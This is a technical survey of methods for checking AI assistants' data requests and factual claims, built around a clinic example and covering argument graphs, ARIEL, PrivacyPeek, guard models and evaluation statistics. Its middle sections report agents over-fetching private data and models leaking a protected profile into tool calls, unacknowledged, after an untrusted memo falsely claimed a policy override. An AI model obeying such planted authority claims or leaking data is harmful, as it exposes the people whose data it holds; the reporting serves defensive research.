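The verdict may change again, because whether the data is necessary also depends on the alternatives. If the patient has already said that the scan is on Tuesday, and only one of the two patients has a scan that day, the assistant can find the right booking without more data. This argument, Scan date, attacks Identity and restores the first verdict.

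| Argument | Original facts | Two patients match | Two match, but the scan date separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not needed | accepted | rejected | accepted |
| Identity | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| Birth date | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Namesake | | accepted | accepted |
| Scan date | | | accepted |
| **Is the number needed?** | **no** | **yes** | **no** |

In the middle column, the clinic needs the number, but its policy still permits asking only for a name and date of birth. If the policy had an exception for duplicate records, the assistant could ask for the number. Without one, the assistant should pass the patient to a receptionist, and the clinic should consider adding the exception. A checker that gave a single verdict on need and permission would hide this gap in the policy.

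A scoring formula is a poor fit for this decision. Suppose the claim "the assistant may ask for the number" starts at 0.5, and Not needed attacks it with a strength of 0.8. A model then writes three supporting arguments, each scored 0.5: the number would speed up the search, reduce typing errors and match the hospital's other forms. DF-QuAD gives them a joint strength of 0.875, which raises the claim to 0.54 and allows the request. But the three arguments only show that the number would be convenient, and adding more arguments of that kind wouldn't show that it is necessary.

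Grounded labels avoid this problem, but they can leave a request undecided, for instance when staff disagree about whether a date of birth is enough. The default under data minimisation is to collect only what is necessary, which suggests that in such cases the assistant should not ask until someone has shown that it needs the data.

The graph also depends on who may add arguments to it. A model could attack Birth date by pointing out that relatives know the patient's date of birth. That objection is fair, but it would reverse the verdict for every patient, even though the clinic has already decided that a name and date of birth suffice. The clinic could let its records supply facts, such as a duplicate name, and let only the people who maintain the policy add arguments about what counts as proof of identity.

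### Deciding from a user's past decisions

A different approach is to infer the answer from decisions that someone has already made. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues, December 2025) presents ARIEL, a system for a personal agent that holds a user's data and receives requests for it. For example, a restaurant might want a phone number to confirm a booking. Similarly, the patient's own agent might have to answer the clinic's assistant.

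ARIEL describes each request by the five parts of an information flow, with the purpose included in the condition of transfer. It then works as follows:

1. In advance, a language model reads the user's past approvals and refusals and sorts possible values into levels. Higher levels mean more sensitive data, a sender with less authority, a less trusted recipient, or a weaker purpose and weaker safeguards. Where the history gives no guidance, the model relies on general norms.
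2. When a request arrives, a program selects the past requests that differ from it in at most one part.
3. The language model assigns a level to the old and new values of the part that differs.
4. The program checks whether each past decision settles the new request.
5. Each decision that does so counts as one vote, and the majority wins. If there are no votes or the vote is tied, ARIEL asks the user.

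For a past request at level $\ell_{\text{old}}$ and a new one at level $\ell_{\text{new}}$, the rules in step 4 are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{approved before and } \ell_{\text{new}} \le \ell_{\text{old}} &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{approve}\\
\text{refused before and } \ell_{\text{old}} \le \ell_{\text{new}} &\;\Rightarrow\; \text{refuse}
\end{aligned}$$

By the first rule, a user who approved giving a bank their full social security number to open an account would also approve giving it part of the number for the same purpose. Approval of the partial number would not imply approval of the full one. Similarly, if a patient has approved giving a clinic their date of birth to move an appointment, and the clinic then asks for an identity number, no rule applies because the identity number is more sensitive, so ARIEL would ask the patient.

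These rules don't test whether the task requires the item. If the model ranked a patient's occupation as less sensitive than a date of birth, ARIEL would approve giving the clinic the occupation, although it isn't needed to transfer the scan. A clinic that used its privacy officer's past rulings this way would need a separate check for necessity.

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on two surveys in which people had judged hypothetical cases of data sharing, one about smart-home assistants and the other about education. They used 60 of each person's answers as the history and tried to predict another 10, which gave 5,000 smart-home requests and 3,020 education requests to predict. On the smart-home requests that people approved, GPT-5's F1 rose from 27.1% when it relied on its knowledge of general norms to 79.0% when it saw the person's past decisions.

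ARIEL's headline result is a 40.6% reduction in errors, based on F1 for approved requests with GPT-5 on the education survey. F1 was 74.4% when GPT-5 was prompted with the history and allowed to answer "undetermined", and 84.8% with ARIEL. But ARIEL decided only 1,603 of the requests, while the prompted model decided 2,961. For a fairer comparison, the table gives F1 for approved requests using only the requests that ARIEL decided. In the table, "prompted" means the model saw the history but could not abstain.

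| Model | Smart home, prompted | Smart home, ARIEL | Education, prompted | Education, ARIEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0% | 87.2% | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 87.4% | 82.0% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5% | 86.6% | 81.8% | 84.0% |

When both methods are compared on the same requests, the reduction in GPT-5's error on the education survey shrinks from 40.6% to about 16%, and on the smart-home survey the methods perform about the same for two of the three models. Most of ARIEL's advantage comes from choosing which requests to leave to the user. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it left 1,203 smart-home requests and 1,339 education requests undecided. These were harder, since prompted Gemini scored only 69.6% and 58.6% on them. GPT-5 rarely identified hard cases unaided, abstaining on only 79 smart-home requests and 59 education requests when given the option.

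Because of that caution, ARIEL asks the user about 24% of the smart-home requests and 44% of the education requests, which many people would find tiresome. When Flemings and colleagues cut the history from 60 decisions to 20, ARIEL settled far fewer requests without asking the user, though its F1 for approved requests fell by only 3.4 points, compared with 8.8 for the prompted model.

Of 20 ARIEL errors examined, ten came from a bad ranking, often because a recipient such as "housemate" appeared only once or twice in the history. Five came from assigning a value to the wrong level, and five from people who contradicted themselves. For example, one person had refused to share bank details for making transactions but approved sharing them for no stated purpose. An agent that follows precedent can't predict such an answer, but it can show the user which earlier decision it relied on.

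Asking the prompted model to reason step by step lowered its scores. In 14 of 20 errors with that method, the model treated different values as equivalent, for instance by approving a housemate as a recipient because the user had approved friends and parents. ARIEL can make the same mistake when it ranks recipients, but a user could find the mistake in the ranking and correct it once.

The tests assume that requests are honest, and the surveys didn't cover AI agents acting on respondents' behalf. ARIEL also ranks each part separately, although sensitivity can depend on the recipient. A person might be less willing to share their income than their social security number with a parent, but more willing with a friend.

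ARIEL comes closest to directly testing argument methods on data requests, but its setup differs substantially from the clinic's. Past decisions act as votes for and against, but they can't attack each other as the clinic's arguments do, and the requests go to the user's agent instead of coming from a model. ArgLLM's experiments used factual claims, and LeanGuard's proofs cover tool calls but not questions in a reply. None of this work measures how many questions that aren't allowed an argument graph would catch, or whether it would catch more than a model judge. A clinic could start its own test with pairs of requests that differ in one fact, such as whether two patients share a date of birth.

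### Fetching more than the task needs

Any such test needs a way to label data as necessary or unnecessary. PrivacyPeek, the June 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, offers one for agents that fetch data through tools. Before running any model, they checked whether removing each item available in a case would prevent the agent from completing the task correctly. If not, they labeled the item out of scope. In one case, a scholarship report contained everything a committee needed, while a spreadsheet with the same name added details of psychiatric treatment.

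They also made sure that the agent had a real choice. In a healthcare case, for example, it could request either every field in the patient's record or only the two laboratory values that the task needed.

The same removal test works on a question the assistant asks a user. If the clinic deletes the identity number from the assistant's request and can still move the appointment, the number was unnecessary. But the result depends on how the clinic defines the task. Zhang and colleagues exclude data that is useful only for confirmation. That rule could exclude the date of birth too if the task is "move the appointment", but the date is in scope if the task is "confirm who is asking, then move the appointment". Zhang and colleagues recommend that the person responsible for the workflow set this boundary with a privacy reviewer or a similar expert, and that the agent not be involved.

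Zhang and colleagues found out-of-scope fetching in all ten agents, and each agent's rate changed by at most about three percentage points when they counted only completed tasks. They then turned off each agent's tools and asked a follow-up question about the sensitive information. In cases where an agent had fetched out-of-scope data, it revealed a protected fact 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. Agents also revealed protected facts in some cases where no over-fetching was detected.

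A privacy instruction in the system prompt reduced out-of-scope fetching but did not eliminate it. The rate fell from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Confidentiality labels inside the data were less reliable. In the cases that had them, five of the ten agents disclosed more under the follow-up question, by at least three percentage points, and three disclosed less by that margin. The labels may have drawn attention to the data, although the labelled and unlabelled cases also differed in other ways. A tool that can return only the fields a task needs would prevent the problem without relying on the agent's judgement.

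### When a document insists that the data is required

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone presses an agent to collect more personal data, which nobody did in PrivacyPeek. In the August 2026 experiment, a model had to prepare a tool call for a product offer. It could see an invented person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, but the policy barred it from including them in the call. In most sessions, a memo from an untrusted source gave reasons for including them, ranging from a polite request to a claim that a compliance manager had overridden the policy.

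The experiment ran five models on each combination of six pressure levels and four policies. A leak means at least one of the four items appeared in the tool call.

| Policy shown to the model | Sessions with a leak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (66.7%) | 48.8% to 80.8% |
| A general rule to minimise data | 18 of 30 (60.0%) | 42.3% to 75.4% |
| A ban on sending the four items without authorisation | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 30.2% to 63.9% |
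| A ban for this purpose and destination that overrides any memo | 8 of 30 (26.7%) | 14.2% to 44.4% |

Leaks were less common overall under stricter policies, but little more can be concluded because each combination of model, pressure and policy had only one session, too few to tell a typical response from an unusual one. Two DeepSeek models had no leaks under the strictest policy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in four of six sessions. Six sessions without a leak are weak evidence of safety, because a model that leaks 39% of the time would still produce that result about once in 20 attempts.

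The scoring also lowers the reported leak rate for one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The test software could read tool calls from only 109 of the 120 responses, and it counted the others as having no leak. It found leaks in five of Claude Haiku 4.5's 24 responses (21%), but it could read only 14 of the 24, so the rate among readable responses was 36%.

When a model leaked data, it usually leaked most of the profile, on average 3.25 of the four items. The text around the tool call often showed no sign of the leak. The two DeepSeek models accounted for 26 of the 60 leaks, and Dong and colleagues found no acknowledgment of an exception to the policy in their responses. A check that reads only the assistant's prose would miss such cases.

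The memo matters for argument-based checks because it is an argument. In the clinic's graph, a planted note such as "the regulator no longer accepts a date of birth as proof of identity" would attack the Birth date argument and reverse the verdict, so an outside document should not be able to add arguments about what the policy permits.

Dong and colleagues propose a program that applies a similar restriction to tool calls. It takes the purpose, destination and permissions from trusted records and ignores any claim of authority in the model's output or a document. In one small replay, it blocked all 12 prohibited calls. In another, it blocked nine more and let through three permitted ones. These results show that the program can block simple copies of protected values, but it would miss a paraphrase, and the replays don't measure how many leaks it would catch in use.

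### Guard models for privacy

A separate *guard model* can screen what an agent is about to send. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, compared guard models with two alternatives. One added fixed privacy instructions to the agent's prompt. The other used an "instructor" model, which read each incoming message and advised the agent before it replied. In their simulations, an agent held some information that it should share and some that it should protect, and another agent asked for both.

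Untrained guards helped only modestly. In 15 scenarios, the share of private items that stayed protected rose from 35.5% with no defence to 47.0% with a guard, averaged over five guard models. The instructor raised it to 75.9%. In their reasoning, the guards repeatedly and wrongly assumed that the agent was allowed to pass on sensitive data because the data had reached it without being blocked. The memos in the tool-call test relied on the same confusion between access and permission.

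Wen and colleagues then improved each defence using examples of its failures and tested it on 100 new scenarios.

| Defence | Private items protected | Shareable items shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% |
| Improved instructions | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| Trained guard | 83.6% | 69.0% |
| Trained instructor | 94.2% | 80.6% |

The trained guard protected far more data, but the agent also shared less of what it should have. The guard could only allow or block a whole message. If a message mixed permitted and private items, the agent couldn't tell from the block which part to remove, and sometimes it kept sending variations until it stopped trying. The clinic's request would cause the same problem if the assistant asked for a name, a date of birth and an identity number in one sentence. Judging each item separately would let the assistant drop the number and keep the rest.

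All the defences performed worse against attackers who searched for their weaknesses. In a new round of attacks, the trained guard protected 50.3% of private items and the trained instructor protected 79.5%. Some attacks worked by falsely claiming urgency, authority or consent.

Guards tuned for safety did no better than ordinary models. Wen and colleagues suggest that some of this tuning targets harmful content, while models built to apply a policy need detailed norms, which the test didn't provide. A clinic with a written policy could supply those norms, so its guard might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

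### Checking the conversation as a whole

Whether a request is allowed can depend on earlier parts of the conversation, such as a search that found two patients with the same details. *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification* (Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero, 2026) proposes translating the whole conversation into logic and checking it against explicit rules. A separate verification agent either questions the model or observes its conversation with a person.

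The method uses three sets of formulas. $\Sigma_P$ contains the rules for conducting the dialogue, $\Sigma_D$ contains what the participants said, and $\Sigma_V$ contains the properties that the conversation must satisfy. The conversation passes if

$$\Sigma_P \cup \Sigma_D \cup \Sigma_V \nvdash_X \bot$$

The symbol $\bot$ stands for a contradiction, and $\nvdash_X$ means that the contradiction does not follow in the logic $X$ that the builder chooses. In the paper's example, the model outputs the assertion that $p$ leads to $q$ and later the assertion that $q$ leads to $r$. If $\Sigma_V$ requires that $r$ not follow from $p$, the two assertions together break the rule and the check fails, though neither breaks it alone.

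In the published version, a participant can only *open* a topic, *assert* an argument consisting of a conclusion and its support, or *close* the dialogue. A well-formed dialogue begins with an opening move, continues with assertions and ends with closing moves, so it cannot include a question that asks a patient for data.

The clinic would have to add a fourth move. It could write $\langle a, \mathit{request}, \langle d, t\rangle\rangle$ when participant $a$ asks for data $d$ to carry out task $t$, and translate each such move into the fact $\mathit{requested}(d,t)$. The properties in $\Sigma_V$ could then include

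$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathit{requested}(d,t) \rightarrow \mathit{permitted}(d,t)\\
&\lnot\,\mathit{permitted}(\mathit{idNumber}, \mathit{moveAppointment})
\end{aligned}$$

When the assistant asks for the identity number, the first formula implies that the request is permitted and the second implies that it is not, so the check fails. The second formula is essential because if the clinic listed only the permitted items without forbidding everything else, the solver could treat the identity number as permitted too. It would find no contradiction, and the request would pass.

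This extension could also handle permissions that change during a conversation. For example, a rule could allow a request for another identifier only after a search has found two matching patients. As with the airline's refund policy, the builder would have to use defeasible rules or write the exception into the general ban.

Nieves and colleagues list several reasons a check can fail, including a break with the dialogue rules, incompatible assertions, and a required property that is too restrictive. The failure alone doesn't show which one applies, so the clinic would need the solver to report which formulas conflict before it could decide whether to correct the assistant or the policy.

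The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment, so it gives no recall or false alarm rate. It also lists translating real model output into formal moves as an open challenge. For example, if the clinic's assistant worded its request as a statement, a translator limited to the three published moves would record it as an assertion.

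## Measuring how reliable a check is

A clinic can't rely on published scores to learn how well a check will work on its own assistant. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) treats each score as a result for a detector and a test together. The score depends on where the errors came from, what was labeled as an error, and whether the test scored whole answers, claims or phrases. Suppose a person marks "must fast for 12 hours" as the error and the check marks only "12 hours". Some measures require identical boundaries, while others accept any phrase inside the marked one. On real annotations where one phrase was inside the other like this, the strictest measure averaged 0.03 and the most lenient averaged 1.00.

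The clinic therefore needs a test of its own, with five steps:

1. Collect a random sample of the assistant's real replies, along with the leaflet, policy and records it had at the time.
2. Write down what counts as a fault, then have two people label every claim and request without seeing the check's verdicts.
3. Divide the conversations into two sets, and use one to choose the prompts, the threshold and every other setting.
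4. Run the finished check on the other set.
5. Report recall, the false alarm rate and precision, each with an interval.

The labellers need to see replies that the check passes as well as those it flags. If they look only at flagged replies, the clinic can measure the check's precision but not its recall.

Choosing a threshold on the test data makes a check look better than it is. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, used word overlap with a reference answer to detect hallucinations. They measured agreement with human labels by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On answers from one model, kappa was 0.40 when they chose the threshold on the test answers and 0.35 when they chose it on other answers. The best threshold also depended on which model had written the answers, so a clinic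 should choose the threshold again whenever it changes the model behind its assistant.

For a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ cases, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval that works reasonably well on small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

In the clinic's earlier test of 100 claims, the check found 15 of the 20 faults, a recall of 75% with a 95% confidence interval of 53% to 89%. It wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 sound claims, a false alarm rate of 10% with an interval of 5% to 19%. These intervals are too narrow if many claims come from the same replies, because one misread leaflet can cause several errors at once. Resampling whole conversations instead of single claims corrects for this.

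The clinic also has to decide how to count missing verdicts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reports a pilot in which about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable until the software enforced a fixed format. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) found that one test set's official scoring program dropped any question without an answer. A check that crashes on hard cases would score higher under that rule than one that attempts them.

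### Natural and injected errors

Natural errors are the ones that matter, but *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes them as infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model, and costly to label. The paper therefore injects errors into correct text. Someone who changes "six hours" to "12 hours" already knows where the error is, so nobody has to label it.

Injected errors can be much easier to find than real ones. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tested how well models locate errors in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an F1 of 0.64 on injected errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. The models ranked in much the same order on both. If the same holds for text, a clinic can use injected errors to choose between two checks, but not to estimate what share of real faults either check will catch.

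Injected errors also need checking. The random details in ValidArgLLM's tests stood out because they didn't fit the surrounding text. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) injected errors into reviews of scientific papers, matching each type of error to sentences where it would look natural. They then used a model to discard edits that left the meaning unchanged, since those would have counted as errors that no check could find.

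*OptArgus* (2026), which looks for hallucinations in mathematical models of planning problems, tests its detector separately on clean examples, injected hallucinations and natural ones. A clinic could do the same, using clean replies to measure the false alarm rate, injected faults to find which kinds the check misses, and natural faults to measure the recall it reports.

Faults in a conversation are hard to reproduce because the assistant may take a different path each time. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by saving an agent's full context just before a likely fault and asking for only the next action. The clinic could save a conversation up to the point where the assistant asked for an identity number, then replay that point. However, the replays would be variants of one case, so they would not be independent.

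### Wrong and disputed labels

Two people who label the same claims will disagree on some of them. The raw share of agreement is misleading when most claims are sound, which is why kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement. If two nurses each call 20% of claims faulty, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.2² + 0.8²). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is 0.69. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, two people reached a kappa of 0.81 on 300 answers.

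Consistent labels can still measure the wrong thing. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared a model judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each panel was internally consistent, but the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. The experts had also seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones, so the panels differed in procedure as well as knowledge. Anyone reporting that a check "agrees with people" should therefore specify which people. In the clinic example, a nurse should label the claims about fasting, while a receptionist may know more about parking.

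Agreement among models cannot replace human labels as a measure of reliability. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five model judges agreed with people 88% as much as the people agreed with each other on one measure of quality, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective measures.

The written definition of a fault also has a large effect. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers to general questions by whether they were true. They gave model judges a short reference answer and a prompt that treated unsupported content as hallucination. On 300 answers from one model, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 of the 147 that people had accepted. With a prompt that distinguished contradicting the reference answer from adding to it, GPT-5.4 flagged 40 of the 147 but missed 17 hallucinations, up from none. Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed, with 28 false alarms under the first prompt and 24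 under the second. The strict definition suits a test of groundedness, but in a test of truth, flagging a claim of free parking would be a false alarm if parking really is free.

Test sets for written policies also have faults. Xiao and Cai audited nine of them by tracing answers to their sources and running the scoring programs. They picked these examples to show what can go wrong, so the table doesn't indicate how common such faults are.

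| Test set | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax | the reference program ignores an instruction to replace negative amounts with zero | 27 of 300 reference answers change |
| LegalBench SARA | the scorer deletes decimal points, so $259,487.13 becomes 25,948,713 | fixing the scorer raises acceptance by over 80 points for each of three models |
| PolicyGuardBench | identical inputs have opposite labels | a check that always treats identical inputs alike disagrees with at least 61 of 11,545 test labels |
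| TheAgentCompany | the scorer checks a cost total but not the required judgement about the budget | an answer with the judgement reversed gets full credit |
| WorkArena++ | the scorer allows gaps of 24 hours where the task allows one | a schedule that breaks the rule passes |

The conflicts in PolicyGuardBench affect only a small share of its labels, but other labels are probably wrong too. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), which introduced the test set, reports that people who relabeled 287 items agreed with 89.8% of the original labels. A check's two-point lead on such a test could be due to label errors.

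Correcting labels can also introduce bias. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited safety test sets by reviewing items that its own system had flagged and the original label had not. It changed a label only if all three reviewers agreed with the system, and it reports flip rates of 14.7% for BeaverTails and 14.4% for ToxicChat. The unanimous agreement makes the corrections credible, but the corrected labels favour the system because the audit looked only for violations that it had found and the labels had missed. A fair audit would also include a random sample of items on which the system and the labels agree.

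A program that assigns labels needs testing too. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) used one to find policy violations in 1,980 recorded agent runs. The program paired each tool call with its result by an identifier that many runs reused, so it sometimes read the wrong result. Comparison with an independently written version of the rules exposed the error, and one count of violations rose from 64 to 79. Labels for the exact kind of fault need more care than a plain "faulty" or "sound". A full human review in *ATBench* (2026) changed few of the safe-or-unsafe labels but made 165 corrections to the more specific ones.

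Label errors distort measured recall most when faults are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 claims are false, and the labellers mislabel 1% of the false claims and 1% of the true ones. They correctly label 99 false claims as false, but they also label 99 true claims as false. A perfect check would flag only half of the 198 claims labelled false, so its measured recall would be 50%. A second person should review every claim on which the check and the label disagree, plus a sample of the rest, before anyone accepts such a figure.

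### When most claims are correct

A check's precision depends on *prevalence*, the share of all items that are faulty. With recall $r$, false alarm rate $f$ and prevalence $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Take a check with a recall of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, and run it on 10,000 claims.

| | Half are false | One in a hundred is false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims | 5,000 | 100 |
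| False claims flagged | 4,000 | 80 |
| True claims flagged | 500 | 990 |
| Precision | 89% | 7.5% |

The check is equally good in both columns. In the second column, a nurse who reviews its flags will find about 12 sound claims for every false one and may soon stop reading them carefully. To make half the flags correct at that prevalence, the clinic would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 0.8% without losing recall.

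In many test sets, half the items are faulty, but a system in use may make far fewer errors. In the legal study by Das and colleagues, about 5.6% of the claims from the system built on GPT-5 were contradicted or unsupported. At that rate, the same check would have a precision of about 32%.

Patients see whole answers, which makes false alarms more frequent still. If an answer contains ten correct claims and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the check wrongly flags the answer with probability

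$$1 - 0.9^{10} = 0.65$$

Keeping the share of correct answers that get flagged below 5% would require a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per claim. But false alarms often occur together in the same answer, for instance when the check misreads a leaflet. If they always fell on the same answers, only 10% of correct answers would be flagged. The clinic should therefore count flagged answers directly instead of calculating the rate from single claims.

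Recall per answer can overstate how often a check finds the error. If one of the ten claims is false, the same check flags the answer 92% of the time but flags the false claim only 80% of the time. In the 12% of answers that make up the difference, it flags only true claims, so someone who reads just the flagged claims will miss the error.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the clinic tests its check on 300 replies that break the policy, and the check catches them all. The true miss rate may still be above zero. If it were $m$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent cases would be $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

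$$m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With no misses in 300 cases, the bound is about 1%. A single miss would raise it to about 1.6%. The clinic would need about 3,000 cases without a miss to lower it to 0.1%.

All 300 cases have to be violations. If one reply in a hundred breaks the policy, a random sample of 300 replies contains about three violations, and a check that catches all three could still have a miss rate as high as 63%. Finding 300 natural violations would take about 30,000 replies, so most builders will write or inject some of the violations themselves.

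The cases also have to be independent. If the clinic makes 300 cases by rewording ten scenarios 30 times each, and the check handles all wordings of a scenario alike, the test has only ten independent cases and the bound is 26%. No bound covers violations unlike the ones tested. The bound also doesn't apply when someone keeps changing a message until it gets past the check, because those cases aren't drawn at random.

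### Finding out what the arguments add

An argument-based check might do well because its arguments help, or because it uses a stronger model, more evidence or more computation. Comparing it with the right baselines separates these explanations.

| Baseline | What a gain over it suggests |
|---|---|
| One direct verdict from the same model, with the same documents | the whole procedure helps, perhaps only through extra computation |
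| A vote over direct verdicts from the same model, using as many tokens as the check | arguments help more than repetition |
| The model's own confidence in the claim, without arguments | the arguments add something to the starting score |
| The same check with arguments taken from other claims | the content of the arguments matters, and not just their presence |

The vote belongs in this list because, in the debate studies, debate's lead over a single direct verdict often shrank or disappeared when it was compared with a vote. Evaluators should put as much effort into the prompts for every baseline as into those for the new check.

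Both methods should judge the same claims, so that the comparison depends only on the claims where they differ. Suppose that, out of 300 claims, a check is right on 25 that the vote got wrong and wrong on 15 that the vote got right. The check leads by ten claims, but McNemar's test shows that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. If the two methods had differed on only ten claims and the check had been right on all ten, the same lead would be strong evidence that the check is more accurate.

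### Repeating the test on the same input

Running a check again on identical input shows how much its verdict varies by chance. Verdicts can change even when a model's *temperature*, which controls random variation in its output, is set to zero, though many builders expect the same answer every time at that setting. Ayyagari ran four judges at temperature zero, ten times each on three common tests. On one test, which compares pairs of answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects the changes come from how cloud services batch and route requests, but didn't test this.

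Other studies found widely varying consistency between repeated judgments. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models judged whole datasets five times at temperature zero with three prompts, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), 21.2% of outcomes on single prompts changed even though nothing else did. Its cases were probably unusually hard because the study compared pairs of answers from two closely matched models.

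Overall scores hide most of this variation between runs. The average in *Behind Aggregate Scores* moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points between runs, because changes in one direction cancelled changes in the other. A steady average is enough for ranking models, but a patient's reply may still pass or fail depending on the run, so a clinic should report the share of claims whose verdict changes as well as the average.

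The next test changes details that should make no difference, such as the order of the documents or the wording of a claim. *Jagged Judges* (2026) gave nine models 14 judging tasks, mostly about safety and toxicity. It repeated each request, added a meaningless string to the prompt, and swapped the order of opposing arguments. On average across these variations, the models changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts. The items were deliberately borderline, so the rates may be lower on ordinary items.

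It then challenged the verdicts, for example by inventing three reviewers who disagreed. Stability under repetition didn't predict stability under challenge. GPT-5 changed 32% of its verdicts after one challenge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7%. Where the right answer was known, 56% to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from it. That share was 70% when another model adapted its arguments to the conversation. If a check lets the assistant contest a flag, such as the one on its 12-hour claim, the test set should include contested flags.

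One way to find unstable items with little compute is to ask several models once each. In *Jagged Judges*, the size of the majority among the nine models better predicted which verdicts would change under challenge than repeated runs of one model did. But a large majority can still be wrong, as the studies of shared errors showed.

Stable verdicts alone are weak evidence that a check is reliable, since a check that passes everything never changes its verdict. A test should therefore pair each reworded claim with a version whose meaning has changed. The verdict should stay the same when "must fast for 12 hours" becomes "may not eat for 12 hours beforehand", and change when it becomes "must fast for six hours". *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) adds a test of the decision rule that collects verdicts under conservative, neutral and permissive instructions. Claims whose verdict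 depends on the instructions are good candidates for human review.

### Confidence and abstaining

Some checks give a confidence with each verdict. The confidence is *calibrated* if about 80% of the verdicts given with confidence 0.8 are right. AUROC, the measure used earlier for Ji's panel, instead measures whether right verdicts tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. If a check reported 0.99 for every right verdict and 0.98 for every wrong one, its AUROC would be perfect but its calibration would be very poor.

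A check can use its confidence to *abstain*, passing doubtful claims to a person. Its *coverage* is the share of claims it decides itself. If the clinic's check gives verdicts on 1,000 claims and 100 of those verdicts are wrong, its error rate on the claims it decides is 10%.

| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Wrong verdicts accepted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100 | 10.0% |
| Confidence 0.7 or more | 85% | 49 | 5.8% |
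| Confidence 0.9 or more | 60% | 24 | 4.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 halves the errors but gives staff another 250 claims to review. The right threshold depends on how bad a wrong verdict is compared with an extra review. If it is ten times as bad, and the confidence is calibrated, the clinic should send staff every claim with confidence below 0.9.

A low error rate can hide missed faults. If 50 of the 1,000 claims were false and the 24 remaining errors were all false claims that the check had passed, almost half of the false claims would still reach patients. The clinic should report how many faults the check caught, missed and sent to staff.

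If confidence is badly calibrated, a simple formula can often improve it. *Temperature scaling*, which has nothing to do with the setting for random output, divides the log-odds of a confidence $s$ by a number $T$ learned from labelled examples:

$$g_T(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. With $T = 3$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.73. The claims stay in the same order, so the AUROC and the error rate at any given coverage don't change. But fewer claims now reach a threshold of 0.9, so the clinic has to choose the threshold again. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found that a related correction cut coverage from 74% to 37% at a fixed threshold, and that the total penalty for errors and abstentions rose.

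### Moving a check to new material

Afrin and Shihab mainly tested whether calibration learned on one kind of task works on another. They asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains that included mathematics, summaries and code. They scored these probabilities with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the true result (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

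The eight small models in the main experiment averaged 0.414, a worse score than they would have got by always answering 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than that baseline, at 0.232. Temperature scaling with only 16 labels from the new domain improved the small models' average to about 0.243. This was a large gain, but it only brought them about level with the baseline, so the correction reduced overconfidence more than it helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

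With those 16 labels, temperature scaling made the Brier score worse in 9% of transfers. Platt scaling, a more flexible correction, made it worse in 34% when learned on another domain. Part of that difference comes from the formula, since temperature scaling learned on another domain made the score worse in only 13%. Each domain had just 40 items, so the exact rates are uncertain. For a clinic that adds a second department, labelling a few claims from that department is still an easy precaution.

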